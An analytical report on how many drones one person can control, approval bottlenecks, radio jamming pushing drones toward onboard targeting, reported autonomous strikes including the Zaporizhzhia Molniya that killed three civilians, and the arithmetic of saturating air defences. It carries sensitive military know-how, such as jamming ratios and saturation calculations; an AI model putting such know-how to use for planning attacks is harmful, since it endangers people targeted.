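In an experiment to measure waiting time, 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones began with planned routes and assigned targets, and the participants changed the plans as events required. Three people worked with a plain table of times, three with a graphic timeline, and three with a timeline and computer recommendations. For the remaining three, the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

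In the busier of two half-hour sessions, the time drones spent waiting for a person cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by 36 to 67 percent. Most of the waiting happened because people didn't notice that a drone needed them. This averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. The group with automatic firing still had a 36 percent reduction. The people who received recommendations spent so long perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. The exact percentages are unreliable because each group had only three people, but the experiment gives a good reason to treat the simple formula as an upper limit.

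Other experiments found limits of around ten when people handled robots individually. In a simulated search task by Olsen and Wood, which *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises, adding robots beyond about eight brought little benefit. Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one person controlled between one and 12 aircraft. Ten drones per operator would be far more than is possible with FPV drones, but an army would still need 1,000 operators to keep 10,000 drones in the air.

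### Ten targets in the same minute

Once software does the flying, the operator's main remaining job may be to approve targets, and requests for approval can arrive all at once. Suppose ten drones reach their targets in the same minute and the operator needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking all ten takes five minutes, so the last drone circles for four and a half minutes before the operator looks at its target. By then the target may have driven away, or the drone may have been shot down.

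Fan-out is an average, so it doesn't show the delays that occur when many drones need approval at once. A drone that flies itself for 29.5 minutes and then needs a 30-second approval has a fan-out of 60. One person can handle 60 such drones if the requests arrive evenly over half an hour, but if they all arrive together, the last drone waits half an hour for approval.

A commander could avoid a queue for approval by spacing the drones 30 seconds apart, but then the defenders could deal with them one by one. More people could share the approvals. Each person can make two a minute, so five people could handle ten drones in a minute, whereas flying them would take ten pilots. The operator could also approve a whole column of vehicles in one decision, or spend less time on each target and risk trusting the software too much. The commander could also let the software select the targets, but the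 time needed for approvals doesn't by itself make that necessary.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest published trials of one person directing many real robots come from DARPA's OFFSET programme, which ended with an exercise in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies one of the two industry teams that took part, led by Raytheon BBN, and concludes that one person can supervise such a swarm.

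The team's two commanders, who had helped develop the system, mostly took turns commanding the swarm. In the main shifts, the swarm had about 80 to 90 real drones and ground robots and between 30 and 125 simulated ones. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a tabletop model, and chose a tactic and a place, such as surveillance of a particular building. Software then picked suitable vehicles nearby, which found their own way. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander chose a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, because one person could not drive that many vehicles.

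A commander can get around the limit of about ten drones by instructing them as a group. If one order takes a minute and sends out 50 drones, the commander spends just over a second on each.

Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm used the readings to estimate their workload every five seconds. Only 3.2 percent of the 12,181 estimates counted as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. The true figure may be higher because the headset left no room for an eye tracker. The researchers used an average from a model for visual workload instead, although they expected watching the display to be a main part of the job.

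The commanders found the work hardest when they had to choose vehicles individually. During one shift, the software assigned real and simulated drones to the same tasks, and one commander had to pick out only the simulated ones because a mistake could have endangered people on the launch site. The commander described being "red lined" when this kind of work was continuous. Directing a hundred robots therefore depended on automatic assignment, because commanders had to choose vehicles one at a time when they couldn't trust the software to do it.

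The second team, from Northrop Grumman, had one operator control 174 vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The operator sketched areas and routes on a map with a mouse, and in one mission needed only nine tactics to send out every available vehicle, according to Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*. But a commander planned the mission, an engineer watched the network and the robots' condition, a field officer ran the launch area, and eight or nine people helped with logistics, launches and safety. Including the operator, that makes 12 or 13 people, or about 14 vehicles per person. This is still at least 40 times as many vehicles per person as with an FPV crew, and some of the staff were there only because it was an experiment.

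Neither team's results provide much evidence about how many attacks one person can judge. Printed markers stood in for fighters, civilians and bombs. When a robot's camera read a marker, software looked up what it represented, so no one had to decide from a blurred image whether a man was carrying a rifle or a shovel. The Northrop Grumman team also did mostly reconnaissance, because its ground robots could not navigate precisely enough to enter buildings. The commanders decided where to send robots and what kind of task to give them, which is a different job from approving a hundred strikes.

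### Newer experiments

In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the volunteers had to report its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to their accuracy. Accuracy fell in every comparison when the number rose by eight, and improved when it dropped by eight. Some volunteers described sudden increases as stressful.

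An operator whose screen goes from eight drones to sixteen may therefore do worse than one who has been watching sixteen all along. In an attack, the number on the screen could jump whenever another unit launches. But the volunteers only had to notice a missing drone, which software can easily do. Hunt and colleagues point out that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and handling unexpected problems. They also consider it impractical to set one manageable swarm size for all tasks.

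*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes software meant to reduce the time a person spends interacting with drones. The user types one sentence, such as a request to check some houses for fire, and the software plans a mission for up to five drones. It then reports the locations of what it found, with camera frames as evidence. The researchers ran 255 simulated missions without human participants, so they did not measure how much work the system saves. Even if it works perfectly, it only shortens the instructions, and a person still has to look at the pictures. In a military version, that would be the step where the person approves an attack.

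### Chinese demonstrations

China has announced higher numbers than those from the American trials, but with far less detail. In January 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV reported a test by the National University of Defence Technology in which one soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). In March, CCTV showed Atlas, a system built by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). The Ukrainian outlet United24 Media reports that one Atlas truck launches 48 fixed-wing drones and one command vehicle manages up to 96. CETC says one person can control all 96.

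The Atlas demonstration gives some idea of what that person might do. The drones examined three similar-looking targets. The system then picked out the one meant to be a command vehicle, attacked it and hit it, according to the Spanish news site Vozpópuli. It is unclear whether a person confirmed the choice. One approval would have been enough, whether the attack used one drone or 96, because there was only one target.

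Vozpópuli says that Atlas launches a drone every three seconds, so a truck can launch all 48 of its drones in less than two and a half minutes. If they reached 48 separate targets at the same intervals, one person who needed 30 seconds for each target would take 24 minutes to approve them all. China would then have to use more people, approve targets in groups or let the software choose. In a 2026 video described by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, CETC's engineers say the drones can operate "entirely on their own without human controls".

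CETC's own research institute is more cautious, warning in an article reported in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. It considers swarms of identical drones a mature technology, but says they still need to get better at recognising small targets in cluttered surroundings. It also complains of hype in the industry and asks for more realistic tests. A company that sells swarms has little reason to invent such weaknesses, so this is probably better evidence than the television footage. If the software has trouble recognising small targets, an operator will need longer to check its choices and will be able to supervise fewer attacks.

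### Orchestration software

Before launching a drone, an FPV crew has to find a target, make sure it isn't friendly, check that no other unit is already attacking it and choose a drone that can reach it. Orchestration software helps with all of these tasks, which saves time for everyone except the pilot.

Ukraine's system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. Developers added functions that soldiers requested, including live drone video with AI analysis, secure messages, identification of friendly forces and a way to keep drones out of each other's path. Delta takes in data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, microphones that listen for aircraft, electronic warfare sensors and allied intelligence. Civilians can also report sightings through a chatbot called eVorog.

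An attack might begin when a civilian reports a vehicle in a wood. A Delta user compares the report with a satellite image and sends a reconnaissance drone to look. The drone's video appears on the shared map, where a commander recognises an enemy air defence vehicle, checks which crews are in range and orders one to attack. Delta has reduced the time spent finding the target and avoided sending two crews to the same vehicle, but each FPV drone still needs its own pilot, so its fan-out is still 1.

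Russia is building Svod, its equivalent of Ukraine's Delta. Its drone units already use Glaz/Groza, a set of programs that civilians developed in response to demand from the front. CSIS says that Russian military theorists have repeatedly named Delta as a Ukrainian advantage, which may explain why Russia is hurrying to build Svod. CSIS expects orchestration software eventually to make decisions itself, from detecting a target to choosing the weapon. Combined with drones that fly themselves, such software could run an attack without a crew. In its present form, Delta may increase the demand for pilots, because an army that finds more targets has more reasons to launch drones.

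The United States has no single system of this kind. Its Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026, handles intelligence and targeting, but CSIS says it was not designed to coordinate thousands of drones in real time. Manufacturers such as Anduril and AeroVironment supply control software that works only with their own drones. The fan-out formula applies to identical drones, and someone who has to switch between several manufacturers' programs will probably control fewer drones than someone who uses only one program.

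### Whether operators run out

Most stockpiled drones are in crates, and at the launch rates estimated earlier, Russia would need at most about 10,000 people on duty and Ukraine about 8,000. Supporters of automation can reply that armies at war are short of people even for jobs that size. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukrainian front-line units often have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, and that analysts put the total shortfall at 300,000. This is a convincing reason for Ukraine to use fewer people to operate its drones. The argument is weaker for the United States, China and Russia, because Ukraine is fighting a much larger enemy and its shortage is unusually severe.

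One-way attack drones can require almost no operators. A Shahed in its original form flies a preset route, so its neglect time in the formula is the whole flight. This works against a fixed target such as a power station, but not against a train or a mobile air defence launcher, which may have moved by the time the drone arrives. Each Geran redirected to a moving target needs an operator's attention again. The number of operators an army needs therefore depends more on how many moving targets it wants to hit than on how many long-range drones it owns.

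China and Russia could also train more operators. China has the world's largest armed forces, and the 30,000 to 60,000 people needed to launch 10,000 FPV drones in an hour would be a small part of them. Getting the crews close enough to their targets would be harder. A basic FPV drone flies about 19 km, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest point. In an invasion, the crews would have to cross with their drones, taking up space on ships that other troops also need. China would therefore have good reason to automate the flying even if it had more than enough trained pilots.

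Automating flight still leaves open who chooses the targets. Approving a target takes far less of a person's time than flying a drone to it, and approvers can work far from the front and serve many units, as long as the video links hold. Supporters of full autonomy argue that approval becomes the next bottleneck once software does the flying, as it does when ten drones arrive in the same minute. At 30 seconds per target, one person can approve 120 an hour. If the 10,000 drones arrived evenly over an hour, 84 people could approve every target individually, so a shortage of operators is a much better reason to automate flight than to automate target selection. It would take 500 people if all the drones arrived within ten minutes, and 5,000 if they arrived within one.

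## Radio jamming and onboard targeting

Eighty-four people could approve 10,000 targets in an hour only if each drone's video reached them and their answers reached the drone. Both depend on a radio link, which CSIS described in July 2026 as the critical weakness shared by today's drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats. When jamming, terrain or distance breaks the link, the operator usually loses the machine. If links fail often enough, militaries have a reason to automate even if they have enough operators.

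### Why a nearby jammer beats a distant operator

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies a drone listens to. It can overpower the operator's transmitter mainly because it is closer to the drone. Radio waves spread out as they travel, so at twice the distance the same energy covers four times the area, and a receiver picks up a quarter as much. With equal antennas and open air, the ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is:

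jamming / signal = (jammer power / operator power) × (operator distance / jammer distance)²

Suppose an operator with a 1-watt transmitter sends a drone towards a vehicle 11 km away that carries a 10-watt jammer. The ratio of jamming to signal at the drone depends on each transmitter's power and distance, regardless of how many drones are flying. After 1 km, the jammer is still 10 km away and the ratio is 10 × (1/10)² = 0.1, so the operator's signal is ten times stronger than the jamming. After 10 km, the jammer is only 1 km away and the ratio is 10 × (10/1)² = 1,000. The operator would need a 1,000-watt transmitter just to match the jamming, and the enemy would easily find a transmitter that strong.

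A ratio above one does not always break the link. Many radios hop between frequencies, which forces the jammer to spread its power over all of them, and hills and buildings weaken the noise as well as the signal. Portable Russian jammers protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Bigger jammers that run on generators disrupt much larger areas. Ukraine's own jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones too, and this interference probably gets worse as both armies use more drones and jammers.

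Links also fail without jamming. As an FPV drone descends to attack, a hill or building can block the signal between it and the pilot. Even a working link can lag by two to three seconds, according to CSIS, and a truck travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres in that time.

According to the Institute for the Study of War, air defences and electronic warfare were so dense for about three years that neither army could use aircraft or drones to cut off the other's supplies behind the front. Russia probably began to succeed in 2025, using newly adapted FPV drones and other one-way weapons.

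### From finding the way to finding a target

Engineers have responded by automating parts of the pilot's job onboard the drone. They started with navigation, because jammers also overpower the faint signals from navigation satellites. Ukraine's long-range drones must cross a belt of Russian electronic warfare about 60 km wide along the border. An onboard computer compares sensor readings with satellite and terrain data loaded before launch, and follows a route that usually has more than 1,000 points.

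Some of the heaviest jamming in the war has led Ukraine to automate drone navigation, but people still make every decision about the attack, including which targets to strike. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of Ukraine's successful strikes on Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan describing the target and the mission minute by minute. Operators still fly most of the final approach by hand.

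Terminal guidance goes further by automating the last part of the flight. A module made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, consists of a camera and a small computer. It costs $50 to $100, or 10 to 20 percent of the price of a basic FPV drone. The pilot flies until a truck appears on the screen, then flips a switch. One program tracks the truck while another flies the drone into it. The pilot still finds, identifies and chooses the target, but cannot call off the attack if the radio link fails after the switch is flipped. Like an artillery shell in flight, the drone will then keep going even if a civilian car pulls up beside the truck in the last five seconds.

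Terminal guidance is enough only if the drone can lock on from farther away than the jamming reaches. CSIS reports that lock-on range has grown from about 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in good conditions. Against a jammer with a 300-metre reach, a pilot with the older lock-on range had no time to lock on before the jamming began. With a 1 km range, the pilot of a drone flying at 100 km/h has about 25 seconds to recognise the target and lock on. Better software has therefore made it easier for a person to choose the target, at least against small jammers.

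Onboard targeting that needs a pilot to pick the target does not help when jamming covers many kilometres and cuts the link long before the target comes into view. Some drones can hold their speed, height and direction until they leave the jammed area, where the pilot takes over again. If the target is inside the jammed area, the pilot cannot regain control before the drone reaches it.

Onboard target selection removes the need for a link because the software searches for, recognises and chooses the target. It can use much the same parts as terminal guidance. One targeting kit that CSIS describes already picks out tanks, trucks, infantry and civilian cars from 1 km away, and its maker is working on missions in which the drone searches a zone and attacks what it finds there. The Fourth Law has a similar plan, in which pilots would launch the drone and mark a point on a map, and the drone would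 bomb its target and return in complete radio silence.

### Terminal guidance in combat

Ukrainian units and manufacturers told CSIS that onboard guidance raises the share of attacks that hit from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. CSIS summarizes this as three to four times more likely to succeed, although the ranges allow anything from 3.5 to eight times. The gain is smaller for highly skilled operators, who CSIS says hit 30 to 50 percent of the time by hand, so the software would make them 1.4 to 2.7 times as successful.

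Nobody measured these rates in a trial where the same crews attacked similar targets with and without the software, and some of the people who supplied the figures also sell the software. Crews may also save their better drones for tanks and guns, which are easier to hit than running soldiers. A "hit" only means that the drone struck within a reasonable distance of the aim point. The software plausibly raises hit rates because it deals with jamming, delay and pilot error, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

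Later reports describe wider use but give no better measurement of it. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a January New York Times article, describes Ukrainian drones that resist jamming and finish the attack without a pilot. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that by October both armies were using AI-powered drones and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

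Terminal guidance also saves labour, if the interview figures are roughly right. CSIS says that crews who used to need eight or nine drones per target can often manage with one or two. If each crew launches five drones a day, an army that wants to hit 100 targets a day would need 170 crews at 8.5 drones per target, but only 30 at 1.5. New operators can learn to use the guidance in a day or less. An army short of people therefore gets much of what it wants from automation while a person still chooses every target.

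Russia has fitted large numbers of a cheap drone, the Molniya ("lightning"), with terminal guidance. The small fixed-wing aircraft is made of foam and plywood, initially cost about $300 and first appeared at the front in 2024. All versions now in mass production have basic AI functions, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, an older design that does a similar job but costs around $50,000. The standard Molniya's software follows whatever moving, high-contrast shape the operator has locked on to, and cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. CSIS calls this a "pragmatic response" to electronic warfare and sees no ambition for full autonomy behind it.

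Outside observers have difficulty judging how much a drone does by itself. Russian reports credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian boats, which suggested very capable onboard guidance. But Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person was steering.

### The V2U

Russia's V2U is the drone most often cited as fully autonomous. It carries up to 3 kg of explosive over 40 to 60 km, or more than 100 km with a petrol engine. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, so an operator could have stayed in contact. Those recovered that October and November had no modem or other means of communication. Russia did the opposite with the Geran, adding modems and radios over the same war.

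A drone without a radio has no operator after launch, but it could be flying to a fixed point chosen beforehand, as the first Gerans did, rather than selecting its own target. The onboard computer is better evidence that the software selects targets, because it reportedly runs a network trained to find vehicles, infrastructure and people. CSIS says the drone relies on contrast, shape and motion and does not classify what it sees. That is not quite consistent with the open-source network CSIS names, which sorts objects into categories.

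CSIS also describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then struck together. If the software did this, it chose both the target and when to attack. But the V2Us that Ukraine recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the group. CSIS also infers from photographs, but cannot confirm, that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, which would let them coordinate without radio.

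At least some versions of the V2U probably select targets themselves, and CSIS also calls this "likely". CSIS's case would be stronger if someone recorded a V2U without a modem passing one possible target and attacking another.

### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine may have been the first to kill soldiers with fully autonomous drones. In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads a Ukrainian drone company, told reporters that in a 2024 test ten quadcopters went to the front in what he called "Terminator mode", to destroy anything they found in a given area. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) was the first to report the test. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that there was no video feed or other link and that the company has not repeated the trial.

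There was no video, so nobody saw the attacks. The aggregator Particle News reports that later reconnaissance found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed truck. Something else could have killed the soldiers on a busy front. The only named witness also makes drones, and he spoke at a press event two years after the test. The account is plausible because the technology existed, but it offers much less evidence to check than a case with wreckage.

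There is better evidence for more recent tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was Ukraine's defence minister until mid-2026, told The New York Times that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets by themselves. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that nobody has reported deaths from these attacks. The tests appear to go beyond Ukraine's official doctrine, which reportedly still requires a person to make the final choice.

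### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) is the fullest account. It is a New York Times report, published seven weeks later, that draws on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team.

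Russia had been testing AI-guided Molniyas over the city since May, according to Ukrainian officials. It aimed some at fuel pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and others at military recruitment offices. In late June, Ukrainian crews shot some of the drones down for the first time and reported that Russia typically launched up to ten at a time. A report by sUAS News (2026) carries their account, but reads like publicity for the interceptor's maker.

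Before launch on 6 July, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. It flew with about five others, and Ukrainian air defence crews detected no radio signals from any of them. Near the station, the drone failed to get past an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded close to people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

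Investigators found that the drone had cameras but no antennas. It carried a type of Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars and is often found in Russian weapons. The computer's memory was not encrypted, so they could view the terrain pictures the drone used to stay on course. They say they could also read code listing the kinds of object it was meant to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

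They inferred from the missing antennas and the radio silence that nobody was steering the drone, which is a strong inference. They also inferred from the code that the software was choosing its own target near the station and that the target was "most likely" a propane tank. This is reasonable but less certain, because the drone crashed before its target was clear. The computer alone proves little. UNITED24 Media quotes analysts who say that a Shahed-type drone uses the same model of computer for terminal guidance.

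Outsiders have confirmed only a small part of this. Reporters photographed the computers in two other Molniyas that had failed to explode, and Nvidia identified the model from the pictures. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Nobody has published the code. Ukraine has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless, but it could have done so more easily by pointing to the Russian drones with human pilots that regularly kill Ukrainian civilians.

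People made more of the decisions in this attack than the phrase "guided entirely by AI" suggests. They chose a civilian petrol station in a city and sent an explosive drone to it. The software chose, at most, which object at the station to hit. Under the Pentagon's directive, a defender of the attack could argue that the tanks at one named station are a specific target group and that the drone was therefore semi-autonomous, like the one sent against a particular column of vehicles. The ICRC would probably disagree, because the drone was to strike when its sensor matched an object to a general profile. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it met along the way, it was autonomous under both definitions. It is unclear from the published accounts how widely it was searching.

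A navigation failure caused the deaths. A pilot with a working video link might have seen the building and steered around it, or seen people and broken off. A drone flying to programmed coordinates could also have hit the wall.

The choice of target also helps explain why Russia was using this software. A petrol station does not move and its coordinates are public, so a drone with reliable satellite navigation could hit it without recognising anything. When satellite signals are jammed, a drone that navigates by landmarks may arrive some distance off, and software that recognises the station's tanks can correct the last part of the flight. Tanks and pumps may also be convenient test objects, because they stay in one place and look much the same everywhere. Kramer writes that it is not clear why Russia picked them.

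### Whether it was the first

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told The New York Times that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, omits "civilian" and calls them the first Russian-inflicted deaths without a human in the loop. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, suggests that it may be the first time Russia has used a drone of this kind, which is hard to reconcile with its use of the V2U. CSIS's paper on Russian drones also mentions civilian casualties from the V2U, but Bondar's description could still hold if those were injuries or less well-documented deaths.

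The oldest rival claim comes from Libya. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones a year earlier to hunt down retreating soldiers of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, among the weapons and said it could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not say that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in that mode, and it did not attribute a particular death to one, but many newspapers reported the episode as the first killing by an autonomous drone. The manufacturer says the drone cannot attack until an operator confirms the target.

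If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, Ukraine's 2024 test is the stronger candidate for the first deaths from AI target selection. The Zaporizhzhia case is the best documented so far, because the victims were named and a computer was recovered. None of these was the first killing by an autonomous weapon as the ICRC defines the term, because its definition covers sea mines, which have been sinking ships for well over a century.

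In the same month as the strike, CSIS concluded that nobody had yet fielded complete onboard autonomy. The strike does not contradict this, because CSIS was applying a much stricter test than either definition of an autonomous weapon. Its test requires a drone to receive a goal and work out the rest, including its route, how to find and identify the target, and how best to strike. The Molniya received its destination from its operators and could not get past an apartment building. Even a weapon as simple as a mine can select its own target.

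### Fibre-optic drones

Fibre-optic FPV drones are the best evidence that jamming need not lead to autonomy. Each drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it as it flies. The fibre carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video as light, so radio jammers have no effect on either. The drone can also fly low behind a hill without losing contact, and its link gives off no radio signal for the enemy to detect. The pilot sees the target until impact and can break off at any time, so human control is stronger than with terminal guidance.

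Both armies use fibre-optic drones, although each drone still needs its own pilot. Fibre therefore makes sense only for an army that is losing drones to jamming and has enough pilots to fly the ones that get through. Its use by both armies suggests that jamming was a more urgent problem than a shortage of pilots.

However, CSIS notes that the cable adds weight, leaves less room for explosives and shortens the flight. Each extra kilometre of range requires another kilometre of fibre, which can snag on a tree or break. Pilots also have to stay within a cable's length of their targets while both armies hunt drone pilots. A Molniya-2 can fly up to 80 km, and onboard guidance lets it resist jamming in the final stretch without giving up range or payload. Fibre therefore suits short attacks near the front and becomes less practical as the distance to the target grows.

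More expensive radios are another way to keep a person in control. Early in the war, Russian jamming badly disrupted the X2, a drone made by the American company Skydio, because it used fixed frequencies. The V-BAT, a larger reconnaissance drone from the American company Shield AI, kept working against seven powerful jammers at a Ukrainian test range in 2024. It used frequency hopping, stronger links and software that works out its position without satellites. It then flew 95 km into contested territory and sent back the position of a Russian air defence battery, which Ukrainian rockets hit. But the company could build only 120 a year at the time. An army can afford such equipment on a few hundred reusable aircraft much more easily than on a million drones that each fly once.

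### Jamming or fleet size

Jamming explains the automation seen so far better than fleet size does. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine contracted for in 2024, only about 10,000 (0.5 percent) had AI-enhanced autonomy, so the fleet grew very large while people still flew almost all of it by hand. Automation then appeared first where links were weakest, in satellite-free navigation and in the last kilometre of an attack. Russia removed the modem from the V2U, which makes the drone harder to jam. Reducing the need for pilots is a less likely motive, since terminal guidance had already made their job shorter and easier.

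The reported cases of target selection also involved very few drones. Ukraine sent ten in 2024, seven V2Us took part in the May 2025 incident, and about six Molniyas flew at Zaporizhzhia. Even with full FPV crews, each attack would have needed at most 60 people. The fighting so far does not confirm that armies will need the software for much larger attacks. Some planners may well expect to need it later and be testing it now for that reason, and a supporter of the argument from numbers could add that every new weapon starts with small tests.

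A shortage of people is another reason to automate, mainly in Ukraine, whose officers told CSIS that they want machines to replace soldiers in direct combat. Pilots are hard to train and have become prime targets. These reasons apply even to a small fleet. The size of the fleet is more likely to affect how fast the software spreads, because once a guidance module costs $50 to $100, a factory can put one in every drone it makes.

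The second premise therefore holds for many radio links, though not because of scale, and the third holds only in part. Against a small jammer, a pilot can lock on to the target from outside the jammer's range or control the drone through a cable. The case for letting software choose the target is strongest when the target moves, is far behind the front and is inside a large jammed area, so that nobody can see it when the drone arrives. A war over Taiwan could produce many such targets. Whether China launched a hundred small drones from its coast or a million, they would have to cross the Taiwan Strait, which is much wider than a practical cable could reach, and most would be below the radio horizon of a pilot on the shore.

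## Mass attacks and the time left for human decisions

Human control can also fail when too many weapons arrive in too little time. This is mainly a problem for defenders. An attacker can spend days choosing targets, while the people guarding a power station may have only a few minutes between the first radar contact and the first explosion.

### A hundred drones in 200 seconds

Saturation is an attack by more weapons than a defence can engage in the time available. In the simplest case:

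drones engaged = launchers × (detection distance / drone speed) / time per shot

Suppose 100 drones approach a power station at 50 metres a second, the speed of a Shahed, and radar detects them 10 km away. The defenders have four launchers and 200 seconds before the drones arrive. If a person approves every shot and each shot takes 20 seconds, each launcher can fire ten times. Together they can engage 40 drones, and the other 60 get through. If software fires automatically every 5 seconds, the same launchers can fire 160 times, enough to engage all 100 drones.

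That is a strong argument for automatic fire, but the defenders could engage more drones without it. Ten launchers with human approval could engage all 100 drones, and so could four with a radar that detects the drones 25 km away. Approvals can also overlap. If checking the target takes 15 of the 20 seconds, three people per launcher could stagger their checks so that one finishes every 5 seconds. The four launchers could then engage 148 drones, with 12 people approving shots instead of four.

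Faster drones leave defenders less time to fire. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 can reach about 500 km/h, according to CSIS, and would cover the 10 km in 72 seconds. In that time, the four launchers could fire 12 shots with human approval or 56 automatically, so automatic fire would not be enough either.

The example leaves out misses and decoys. If half the shots miss, 160 shots destroy about 80 drones. According to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026), only 3,065 of the 5,131 Shahed-type drones that Russia launched in December 2025 were strike drones. Defenders who could not tell decoys from strike drones would have fired about 40 percent of their shots at decoys.

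Real defences have several layers. Aircraft and long-range missiles thin out an attack before it reaches the last launchers, which might face 20 drones instead of 100. Jamming also helps, because one jammer affects every drone within range and nobody has to decide on each one separately. A Ukrainian air force official said in early 2026 that electronic warfare neutralised nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks.

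### What it costs to stop a drone

Defenders can run out of money or missiles before they run out of time. The cost exchange compares what an attacker spends on an attack with what the defender spends to stop it. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll puts the price of a Shahed at $30,000 to $50,000, so 100 of them cost $3 million to $5 million. The table shows the cost of firing one American weapon at each drone. The missile prices come from Pryhodko's *The Cost of Interception* (2026), the rocket price from Small Wars Journal's *The MQ-9 Gets Cheaper Teeth* (2026), and the interceptor drone prices from Altman's *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds* (2026).

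| Weapon | Approximate price | One shot at each of 100 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE missile | $4 million | $400 million |
| AIM-120 air-to-air missile | $1.4 million | $140 million |
| AIM-9X air-to-air missile | $500,000 to $550,000 | $50 million to $55 million |
| Coyote interceptor drone | $150,000 | $15 million |
| APKWS guided rocket | $25,000 to $40,000 | $2.5 million to $4 million |
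| Merops interceptor drone | $15,000 | $1.5 million |

A defender using Patriots spends at least 80 times as much as the attacker, but one using Merops spends less than the attacker, even if half the Merops interceptors miss.

Some defence analysts think this is the wrong comparison. Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defence officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the price of an interceptor should be compared with the loss it prevents. By that measure, a $4 million missile that saves a $2.5 billion destroyer is cheap. Tom Karako of CSIS similarly told reporters that operational success is what matters, according to Breaking Defense's *Iran’s targeting of our THAAD/TPY-2 radars is a ‘big freaking deal’* (2026).

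They are right about any single shot, but a missile fired at a drone today can't be used against a ballistic missile tomorrow. By July 2026 the United States had fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors left, according to CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. Lockheed Martin delivered 620 in 2025 and has agreed to raise production to 2,000 a year over seven years. Russia now launches almost 2,000 drones at Ukraine in a week. Mitchell accepts that using Patriots against the cheapest drones is unsustainable, and wants cheaper weapons to shoot them down.

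Switching to cheaper weapons can again leave defenders needing many operators. A Patriot missile guides itself after launch, but an interceptor drone may need a pilot. Replacing 100 missiles with 100 piloted interceptors could require up to 100 pilots in the same few minutes. Defenders therefore have a good financial reason to let software fly their interceptors, whether or not a person still picks the targets.

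### The record over Ukraine

In October 2025, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles at Ukraine, or nearly 24 drones for every missile, according to CSIS. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X* gives almost the same number of drones but 270 missiles, a ratio of about 20 to one. British military intelligence, quoted in Kyiv Post's *British Defence Intelligence Update Ukraine 16 January 2026*, said the drones complicate Ukraine's air defence and make Russia's best missiles more likely to survive.

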